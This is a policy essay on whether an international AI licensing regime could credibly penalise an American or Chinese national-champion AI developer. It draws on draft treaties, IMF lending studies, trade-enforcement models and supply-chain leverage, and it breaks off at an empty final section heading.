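# Whether an international regime can sanction a superpower's national AI champion

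## What revoking a superpower-backed developer's licence would involve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Many proposals for governing it internationally rely on licences. A developer would need official permission before training or releasing such a model, on terms that follow rules many states had agreed on. An AI regime here means those international rules together with a common body that applies them to member states and their companies and checks that they comply. Its heaviest sanction against a developer would be to revoke its licence, which means withdrawing permission to train or deploy and imposing penalties to enforce the withdrawal.

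The companies at the frontier of AI are American and Chinese. The United States and China (the two superpowers here) have reason to treat them as national champions, meaning companies whose success a government regards as a national interest and protects, whether or not it owns them. Could anyone revoke such a company's licence, or would the threat constrain only members too weak to resist it? This question assumes that inspectors have already found a breach, which is a difficult but separate problem.

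A regulator can require licences at several stages of AI development. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how an American system might deal with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a given model there and a third to offer it to customers. Losing the data-centre licence would stop the training. Losing only the deployment licence would leave a finished model on the company's servers, where its own staff could still use it. Smith had in mind a national regulator, which has the support of courts and, as a last resort, police, whereas an international body would have neither.

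Three proposals describe in some detail how an international regime would work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own frontier models, developers and large data centres, and the organization would check that it did so properly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would monitor firms and data centres directly, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny advanced AI chips to countries that fell short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a whole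 treaty, closer to a ban with permits than to ordinary licensing. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. A fourth proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

No such regime exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement is missing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 UN member states had seats at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with a second session due in New York in May 2027. The dialogue is a forum and does not issue licences. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider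 a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign. Neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, and President Trump rejected global AI rules in November. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own plans. According to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), these agree on independent testing and a US-led body, which is some way from a licence that foreign governments could help to revoke.

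### From finding to penalty

Suppose a licensed developer trains a model far above its permitted scale, and another member state complains. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most explicit procedure for handling this. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, an Executive Council decides whether a violation occurred. If it finds one, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

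A superpower's influence first matters when the Council decides whether to impose a penalty. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and every proactive decision needs both, so a penalty against an American developer would need American consent. The treaty's technical staff could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities, but either Council member could veto the order. The draft makes it much easier to refuse permission than to punish its abuse. A run in the monitored range needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before it starts, so either country can block it alone, but a collective penalty afterwards requires both countries to agree. A member with credible evidence may get round the veto by taking Protective Actions by itself and facing the Council's review later, but it must be willing to act at its own risk.

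Trager and colleagues leave the make-up of their organization's board open, but suggest reserving places for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They also observe that deciding by consensus tends in practice to favour powerful states. Under either arrangement, the superpowers would be on the board when other states proposed to punish them.

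In every field that these proposals take as a model, states carry out the international body's decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then bar a deficient country's airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers either, and its audits matter because ports can detain ships or turn them away. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, whose members then debate how to respond. An AI regime would work the same way. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the treaty by Scher and colleagues, proposes that each state implement the restrictions at home while others verify that it has done so.

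The government of the country where the developer is based has legal authority over the company's headquarters, staff and domestic data centres, so it can order a halt and enforce it. Other governments can ban the company's products, block chip sales to it, and bar it from data centres on their soil. Even these measures require some institutional capacity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of countries and blocs below superpower rank, found that eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates AI models. Of those bodies, only the European AI Office can act on its findings. The other jurisdictions would have to rely on customs, trade or export law. Trager and colleagues concede that software is also harder to control at a border than physical goods.

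Hardware might one day make a revocation take effect sooner. Belfield describes chips with a built-in processor that needs a digital certificate, regularly renewed by another party, without which the chip would slow down or stop. But someone must still choose to withhold the certificate, and a superpower would first have to fill its own data centres with chips that foreigners could switch off. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats such mutual control as the hopeful case and plans for the case where signatories cannot halt each other's development.

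The effect of revocation on the company would depend on which governments enforce it. If its home government does, training stops. If only foreign governments do, the company loses foreign sales and future chip deliveries but keeps its existing chips, engineers and trained models. Belfield argues that the loss of chips would still eventually matter, because new generations arrive so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within years or even months. But a cut-off works slowly, and it may not deter a developer that expects one more training run to give it a decisive lead.

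### Punishing the company and punishing its state

Penalties can target the company that holds the licence or the state that is bound by the treaty. For the company, they mean withdrawing its licence, fining it, or barring its products from a market. For the state, they mean suspending its certification, restricting its trade, or sanctioning its wider economy.

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the national regulator would deal with a developer's breach first. If it withdrew the licence, the country would have met its obligations and would keep its certificate. The international organization would have grounds to withdraw the certificate only if the country let the breach pass. Other members would then stop importing products that depended on that country's AI and stop exporting chips to it. The penalty would affect every developer there, including those that had broken no rule. Belfield's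 chip agreement also works country by country, even though its inspectors would look at individual firms.

A government that protects a national champion can thus turn a case against one company into a confrontation between states by declining to act. Other members can then threaten more damage, since their target is now a whole industry. But carrying out that threat would also hurt them more than banning one company's chatbot, because an embargo on American or Chinese AI would disrupt their own economies and invite retaliation.

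Belfield thought his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. A Chinese developer would then have no licence to revoke, and the agency could put pressure on China only by denying it chips. He expected critics to say that the chip agreement divided the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Critics have long said the same of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons.

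### Two conditions for a working threat

A threat is credible if those who make it would have reason to carry it out when the time came. For the threat of revocation to work, two conditions have to hold. The first concerns the target, which complies only if

p × S > G

where p is the chance that members carry out the penalty, S is the loss it would cause, and G is what the target gains from the breach. If the inequality fails, the target can absorb the penalty, that is, bear it without changing course. The second condition concerns the members, who carry out the penalty only if

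B > R

where B is the value to them of enforcing the rules and R is the cost they would suffer if the target retaliated or left the regime. For a national champion it makes sense to count the company and its government together as the target, because the government can compensate the company for its losses and shares in its gains.

The figures below are invented. The units stand for nothing in particular, and only the comparisons between them matter.

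| Target | G | S | B | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in a middle power | 10 | 40 | 12 | 3 | Both conditions can hold |
| Developer in a superpower | 30 | 20 | 25 | 40 | Both conditions fail |

The middle power's developer stands to gain 10 by breaking the rules and lose 40 if punished, so any chance of punishment above one in four deters it. Members have good reason to follow through, since enforcing gains them 12 and loses them only 3. Because the threat deters the developer, they will seldom have to carry it out.

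The superpower's developer gains more from cheating, perhaps because the forbidden model would put its country ahead in an economic and military race. It loses less from punishment, because it can still rely on a large home market and domestic suppliers. Even if punishment were certain, a loss of 20 would not outweigh a gain of 30. The other members care more about this breach than about the middle power's, so B has risen from 12 to 25, but the harm from retaliation has risen further, to 40.

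The two conditions are connected, because a developer that can see that R exceeds B will expect the members to back down, and its estimate of p will drop towards zero. Even a severe penalty on paper will then have little effect.

Treating the members as a single actor also makes their threat look more credible than it is. Suppose that six states share the benefit of 12 equally in the middle-power case. Each gains 2 no matter who enforces, but a state that acted alone would bear the whole cost of 3. Each would therefore rather wait for another to act, and the threat fails. Trager and colleagues address this free-rider problem by making trade restrictions against uncertified countries a condition of certification itself. Members would have written the penalty into domestic law beforehand, so it would apply by default and governments would need to organize to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge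 that if a key state left, others might follow, and that a small number of large markets could be enough to start the cascade. The United States and China are the obvious examples of such markets.

How easily a member can leave therefore affects R. The treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the state remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest data-centre build so far took, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider racing to catch up. A short notice period makes a superpower's threat to leave more credible. Longer notice and harsh exit terms should in theory deter it from leaving, but it is hard to see who would take its chips if it refused to surrender them.

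Whether people think anyone could punish a superpower's developer depends largely on which of these numbers they dispute. Some accept the numbers and conclude that revocation would bind only weaker members. Finke comes close to this view, assuming for planning purposes that material factors would do little to hold the great powers to an agreement and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

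On a second view, S is larger than 20, because even the strongest developer depends on foreign customers and suppliers. Raising S to 35 would satisfy the first condition if the probability of punishment, p, were above about 0.86, but the members would still lose 40 to gain 25. A very large S could make up for their hesitation, since at 300 any chance of punishment above one in ten would deter.

On a third view, R is smaller for a peer because a rival superpower can withstand retaliation that would cripple a middle power. If it lost 15 units by enforcing and gained 25, enforcement would make sense. Its penalty would also have to do more than 30 units of damage, the amount the target gains from the breach, or the target would absorb it.

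The fourth view relies on the home government to enforce the rules. R is then close to zero, since a state does not retaliate against itself. Washington has already shown that it can act. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. B is doubtful, however, because a government that treats a developer as a national champion shares in the gain from the breach and may see little value in enforcing another body's rules against its own company.

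## The view that only weaker members can be punished

Pessimists argue that an AI regime would make little difference unless it forbade training runs that a superpower's developer badly wanted to carry out. The reward for cheating would be large, so the penalty would have to be larger. Only powerful states can impose penalties of that size, and they have little reason to impose them on themselves or on companies they protect. They also have the most influence over the rules, and they can stay out of the regime if they dislike the result. Revocation would then reach only developers whose governments lacked that power. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from trade, arms control and lending, where researchers have decades of cases to study.

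### Strict rules need heavy penalties

In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars known as the managerial school found that states mostly kept their treaties even though hardly anyone enforced them. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help over punishment. Chayes and Chayes also noted that sanctions usually work better against poor and politically weak countries, and that only major powers can impose them unilaterally.

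Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but argued that this reveals little about how they would behave under a "deep" treaty, meaning one that makes them depart a long way from what they would have done without it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the under-rehearsed orchestras choose easier music, just as states tend to sign treaties that they will find easy to keep.

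The model has two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent unless they agree otherwise. A treaty lowers both tariffs, but either country can gain for a while by raising its own again. The other country then responds by suspending the treaty for a number of periods. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer. Even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

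There is a ceiling because future losses count for less than present gains. Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a loss one period from now weighs 95 per cent as much as the same loss today. A loss of 1 unit in every future period is then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

units today. If a country gains more from cheating than 19 times what it loses in each period of punishment, no length of punishment will deter it. The ceiling could be lower for AI. A state that expected a forbidden training run to give it a lasting lead might also expect to be strong enough later to shrug off the punishment or force an end to it.

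The history of trade rules fits the model fairly well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty from the 1940s to the 1990s, either party to a dispute could block an unfavourable report, and members used authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization and removed that veto. Shipping is similar. Between 1954 and 1978, limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. Later rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and almost all tankers came to comply with the tank rule.

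The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which comes close to banning frontier training, would be very deep by this standard. Downs and colleagues hold that whether a penalty deters depends only on its size, not on whether it is fair or proportionate. Very few states could even try to impose a large enough penalty on a superpower.

### How the IMF treats important borrowers

The best data on selective punishment come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. It pays out its loans in instalments and normally stops when a borrower misses agreed economic targets. Whether a borrower has missed them is usually a technical question, so politics mostly affects how the IMF responds.

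Stone's *Lending Credibility* (2002) studies how the International Monetary Fund treated 26 post-communist countries during the 1990s, using monthly data, a formal model, interviews with participants, and detailed histories of Russia, Poland, Ukraine and Bulgaria. In the model, the Fund punishes violations to keep a reputation for strictness, which encourages other borrowers to behave. Punishing an important country is harder because powerful governments object, so the Fund treats such countries differently, and every borrower knows it. Stone found that large countries, and those that received a lot of American aid, faced shorter suspensions and followed the Fund's advice less. The United States repeatedly shielded Russia, which in his view damaged the market reforms that Washington wanted there.

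Stone then applied the idea to Africa, where he expected it to be harder to confirm because few governments have much international influence. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), he used monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000. His main measure was the "punishment interval", the time between a country going off track and regaining access to the Fund's money. He estimated how this interval varied with a country's ties to the United States, France and Britain, controlling for economic policy and domestic politics.

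| Tie to a leading shareholder | Stone's best estimate of its effect |
|---|---|
| Most American aid, compared with least | Under 6 months of punishment instead of almost 24 |
| Member of the French-backed CFA franc zone | About 17 months shorter |
| Member of the Commonwealth | About 12 months shorter |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the effect of Commonwealth membership could be anything from two weeks to two years. Countries that voted with France most often at the United Nations were also punished for over seven months less than those that did so least often. The size of a country's stake in the Fund made no detectable difference, so having a powerful friend seems to have mattered more than economic weight.

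A rival theory held that the Fund's staff were lenient because more lending justified a bigger budget. If so, the Fund should have been strictest with the countries that its main shareholders watched most closely, and Stone found the opposite. His data are observational, and the ties he measured may partly reflect something else about these countries. However, Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed recent quantitative research and found substantial evidence of major-power influence at every stage of the Fund's lending.

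Falling currency reserves helped to predict when the Fund suspended a programme but not how long the suspension lasted. Suspension was largely automatic, but the Executive Board had to approve any new lending, and shareholders could intervene at that stage. Similarly, the automatic trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would settle only the initial penalty. Someone would still have to decide when the developer had done enough to get its licence back, and a superpower could press for the licence to be returned early.

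Leniency also encouraged violations. Countries without American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its peak. Governments with powerful friends expected light punishment and took more risks. A national AI champion could do the same.

None of Stone's borrowers was a superpower, so applying his results to one requires an inference. A leading shareholder bent the rules for a borrower in which it had only a moderate interest. An American or Chinese AI developer would matter far more to its home government than most African loan programmes did to Washington or Paris, so that government would probably intervene at least as much.

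### Informal control by the strongest member

The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes in the Fund, yet Stone regards it as in control. In a later book, *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he explains this by arguing that international organizations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules govern ordinary business, but when the strongest member cares intensely about a decision, it gets its way through informal channels, and the other members largely tolerate this.

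Other members tolerate some rule-breaking by the strongest member because it has good alternatives to the organization. It can act alone, strike bilateral deals or take the matter to another forum. Whatever it has signed, it cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly. The others would rather have it inside the organization, following the rules most of the time, than outside. In the International Monetary Fund, Stone traces American control to a weak Executive Board and a powerful management, which together give Washington an informal way to influence decisions. He drew on the Fund's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, records of which loan conditions it had enforced, changed or waived, and studies of five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001. His model predicts that the United States will seek exceptions only for important countries, and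 only when they urgently need money.

This makes the problem harder to solve by redesigning the institution. Removing the superpowers' vetoes from Scher and colleagues' draft would let a majority of smaller states order a revocation, but the superpower would still have its chips, its market and the option of leaving. In his 2004 study, Stone recommended making the IMF more independent of its leading shareholders. His later argument suggests why those shareholders would seldom agree to that on the matters they cared about most.

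If the leading state overuses its informal control, other members stop regarding the organization as legitimate, and it becomes less useful to the leading state too. Stone also finds that where no single member dominates, several large ones have to share informal influence and bargain over it. An AI regime that included both superpowers would have two leading members with opposed interests. Each might resist the other's requests for special treatment, or they could agree to overlook each other's breaches.

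### Weakening the rules or staying out

A superpower can often avoid punishment by helping to write a weak penalty before any breach occurs. Downs and colleagues describe how this happens in trade. Political leaders know that a recession or a powerful industry may push them to break the rules, so they agree on penalties heavy enough to prevent constant cheating but light enough to let them cheat when they need to. A government that thought it might want its own developer to exceed a training limit would have a similar reason to keep penalties light.

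A superpower can also decline to join. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration on advanced AI. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Even so, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

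The Paris Call contains no penalties, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the superpowers did not sign. They may have objected to the forum, or seen little point in a vague text. Still, the states whose consent a licensing regime would most need did not accept even an agreement without penalties. Several American companies signed without their government, so Washington has no obligation to hold them to their promises.

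Downs and colleagues suggest leaving out unreliable members as one way to get deep rules. In trade this can work well, because the remaining countries still benefit from trading with one another. Frontier AI is different, because a regime without the United States and China could agree on very strict licences but would have almost no frontier developers to license. Relaxing the terms until both superpowers joined might leave the regime with no rules worth enforcing.

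### The view among critics of AI treaties

Several American writers have applied this reasoning to AI, generally to argue against binding treaties. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that countries comply with agreements "when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". Koonin, a physicist and former US Under Secretary for Science, compares AI with climate policy, where emissions have repeatedly exceeded what governments promised. He expects AI to be harder because a state that holds back gives up military as well as economic advantages. In his view, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on specific states, which is close to saying that enforcement works when strong states direct it at weaker ones.

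Koonin wants to keep the United States at the frontier of AI. He supports transparency requirements at home and narrow agreements on uses such as AI-designed biological weapons, and he considers a comprehensive treaty futile. He argues partly that outsiders could not verify what authoritarian states were doing, but this objection no longer applies once inspectors have found a breach. His point about self-interest still applies, though he supports it with a few historical comparisons and no systematic test.

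In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg expect China to escape punishment under an AI arms control treaty, but not the United States. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it and would use China's power to fend off foreign penalties. Their most relevant precedent, the Treaty of Versailles, suggests that even an undisputed breach may go unpunished. That treaty limited German armaments after the First World War, and the other powers knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond.

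Dodge and Hochberg's confidence in American compliance is less convincing. Stone's work on the Fund shows that Washington bent its rules when American interests were at stake, and domestic courts cannot keep a country in a treaty that its government has decided to leave. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, an advantage they think could last five to ten years. So they believe that one superpower can seriously hurt another, but doubt that a treaty would be the way to do it.

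*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes a shorter version of the argument. It says that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, and it opposes any binding international limits on American AI. All these authors want the United States to remain unbound, so they have a reason to stress how badly enforcement would go. That does not make them wrong, but Stone's data are much better evidence for the general pattern than their examples.

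### How far the argument goes

The argument gives good reason to expect that members would rarely punish a superpower's developer, but it does not prove that they never would. Even in Stone's studies, the Fund suspended important borrowers' programmes more often than those of ordinary countries, because those borrowers broke their conditions more often, though it let them back in sooner. A brief suspension might matter more in AI than in lending, since a developer that lost six months could fall behind its competitors. But the Fund can suspend a loan by withholding its own money, and an AI regime would have no comparable control over a data centre in Texas or Guizhou.

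The pessimists' evidence also suffers from selection bias. Superpowers have seldom joined deep agreements with serious penalties, so other members have had few occasions to decide whether to impose one. Superpowers have also sometimes accepted deep restrictions without the threat of penalties. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, yet had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledge these treaties but doubt they were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing and would probably have built fewer weapons anyway. They also accept that new technology and ideas can reduce the temptation to cheat. A government that came to fear its own developer's models might therefore obey limits that other countries could not force on it.

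The largest gap in the argument is its assumption that members gain equally from enforcing the rules against any country. In Stone's model, the benefit of a strict reputation is the same whichever country has broken the rules, while the downside of punishment grows with the country's importance, so leniency towards important countries follows almost directly. In an AI regime the benefit would grow too, because the developer that is hardest to punish may also be building the most dangerous system. The regime could still function if members overlooked a minor developer's breach, but overlooking one at the frontier could defeat its purpose.

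In the hypothetical example of a superpower's developer, enforcement was worth 25 units to the other members and retaliation did them 40 units of harm. If they came to believe that the forbidden model might cause a catastrophe, the value of enforcement could rise above 40, which would give them reason to act. They would still need a penalty large enough to change the developer's behavior, and the capabilities that alarmed them would probably also make the model more valuable to its owner. They would also have to agree that the model was dangerous before it had done any harm, while the developer and its government were telling them it was safe.

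## The view that foreign markets and suppliers give others a hold on the company

A superpower could do without foreign AI customers for years. A developer might not last that long, because it has monthly bills and competitors at home ready to take its place. It also needs chipmaking machines, chips and memory that come largely from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. On this view, other states should target the company rather than its country. The loss they could inflict (S in the earlier example) might then be well above 20.

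That example treated the company and its government as one target because a government can cover a company's losses, but the government may not want to. If foreign regulators banned one American developer's products, other American developers would pick up many of the lost sales, so the country would lose much less than the company. Washington would then have less reason to compensate the developer or retaliate on its behalf, unless it feared that the customers would turn to Chinese models.

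### What developers earn abroad

Some of the best figures come from Anthropic's draft prospectus. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade, and about 80 per cent of that was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese newswire item on the same prospectus, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026).

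The company has grown quickly since. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) puts its revenue at $17 billion for that quarter and its spending commitments at about $895 billion. If a third of revenue still comes from abroad, a worldwide ban would cost it $5 billion to $6 billion a quarter, while most of its expenses would stay the same. Foreign regulators could also reach much of this business through partners such as Amazon and Google. Such partners brought in about 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and Amazon and Google both have too many assets and customers in other countries to ignore an order there.

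OpenAI looks even more exposed when measured by users, though users are a poor guide to income. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* cites an estimate that nearly 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* compares OpenAI's advertising plans with Pinterest, which earns $7.64 from an American user and 21 cents from one elsewhere. At those rates, ChatGPT's users abroad would bring in only about a fifth of its advertising revenue, though rich European and Asian markets should do better. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about 51 per cent of its revenue outside the United States in early 2026, going by the regional shares in OpenCapital's *Percentage of revenue*. Most of that comes from advertising and other older businesses, so a ban on Gemini alone would affect only a small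 part of it.

Chinese developers vary more. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, got 11.6 per cent of its revenue from overseas in the first half of 2025, according to Cheng's *AI prowess redefining business niches* (2026), while its rival MiniMax put foreign users first. A year later, Zhipu's half-yearly revenue had grown fivefold to 954 million yuan, but it spent more than twice that on research, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A company in that position depends on its investors' money, and losing its foreign customers would hardly change its plans.

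Foreigners also supply some of the capital. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Investors cannot easily withdraw money they have already put in, but they can refuse to join the next funding round. Host governments could also close a developer's foreign data centres, such as the ones planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, though a developer that expected this would keep its most important training runs at home.

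### Hubs in the supply chain

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explained why trade that looks mutual gives some states so much power. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state can use a hub if it has legal authority over it, and the laws and agencies to give orders to the company running it. It can then watch what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

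Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from both Washington and Brussels. In 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, although the European Union still supported the deal. Europe had legal authority over SWIFT because it is a Belgian company, but American threats had more influence on it.

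A few companies supply much of the hardware that AI depends on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. Each of these chips also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that is stacked beside the processor and made almost entirely by three companies. A supplier could estimate from its orders how much computing power its customers planned to install, and could slow them down by halting deliveries.

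| Input | Who controls it | Hold on American developers | Hold on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced printing machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Slow, because existing factories run until they need parts or new machines | Already used: the Netherlands has not let ASML sell them to China |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) | Fast and severe | Largely used already |
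| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Severe, since Micron could not fill the gap | Partly used: American rules restricted sales in 2024 |
| Chipmaking chemicals and coating machines | Mainly Japanese companies | Slow but broad | Considerable, because Chinese factories still buy them |
| Chip designs and design software | Mainly American companies | Little or none | Firm, but in American hands |

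Middle powers could not get this kind of influence by outspending the superpower. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts American private investment in AI at almost $286 billion in 2025 and observes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching the superpower's spending. Chatham House advises them to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, and Forethought similarly recommends that they build up industries that powerful AI will need, such as semiconductors.

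Restricting supply is harder to aim at one company than restricting market access, though. TSMC sells to Nvidia and Google, which supply chips to many developers. To cut off only Anthropic, Taiwan would need Google, Amazon and others to withhold their chips from it. If Taiwan stopped supplying those companies instead, it would hurt every large American AI company at once and give them all a reason to ask Washington for help.

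### The trade penalty, step by step

Trager and colleagues would use both markets and supplies as leverage. Suppose an American developer trained a forbidden model and the American regulator let it keep its licence. The international organization would first examine whether American regulation worked in practice as well as on paper, much as the Financial Action Task Force rates how effectively governments stop money laundering. If the regulation did not work, the United States would lose its certificate.

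The import bans that followed would cover AI services and also goods whose supply chains included American AI. A company in one member state that had built its accounting software on an American model might therefore be unable to sell it in another. Because so many businesses now use American models, members would have to interpret this rule narrowly or disrupt much of their trade with one another.

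Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from existing export-control groups for the accompanying ban on chip exports, such as the "no undercut" policy that stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing seller. Under that policy, Samsung could not take orders that TSMC had turned down. In the strictest version, any member that failed to apply the import and export bans would lose its own certificate, and its companies would face the same treatment as American ones.

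This last step gives the scheme most of its force, but it can also make the scheme fail. Suppose a member earns 10 units a year from AI-related trade with the United States and 6 from such trade with all the other members. If the United States is uncertified, the member loses 10 by enforcing the ban and 6 by refusing, so it refuses. It would enforce the ban against a middle power whose trade was worth 1 unit. The threat to expel disobedient members works only while the remaining members are together a more valuable market than the target.

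Trager and colleagues cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports trade penalties in general, but the finding is an average and doesn't show whether they would work against the country with the largest market. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that governments undermine multilateral export controls when they aim them at particular countries for strategic gain. An AI regime would have this problem if its members withheld chips from China after a breach but kept supplying the United States.

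### A coalition without the superpowers

In 2025 Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti proposed that middle powers begin without either superpower. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, had argued that access to AI would overwhelmingly decide which states prevailed, and that the leader's advantage would keep growing once AI did most AI research. Middle powers would then be at the winner's mercy, so they have a strong reason to stop the race.

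Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of non-members' AI services. The agreement would set out in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger a response and what each response would be. Responses would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. A verification system like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would operate alongside these penalties, and a superpower could end its isolation by joining that system.

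The proposal would require a lot from countries such as Japan or the Netherlands. Every member would have to act at the same moment, so that a superpower could not single out the first to move and all would share the harm from retaliation. The first version of the proposal gives no method for stopping Washington from offering one member a private deal to leave. Heavy penalties for members that leave might help. Without them, the coalition would depend on governments being so convinced of the danger that no offer could tempt them.

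The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India could roughly meet that threshold together, though neither is home to TSMC, SK Hynix or the Japanese chemical companies. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have less than a tenth of world output and under 3 per cent of the population, so they would fall far short. The threshold therefore secures a large market but does not guarantee control of the inputs that are hardest to replace. The authors also concede that their penalties would weaken with time. A superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept complete isolation for a chance of permanent dominance.

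### American influence over the suppliers

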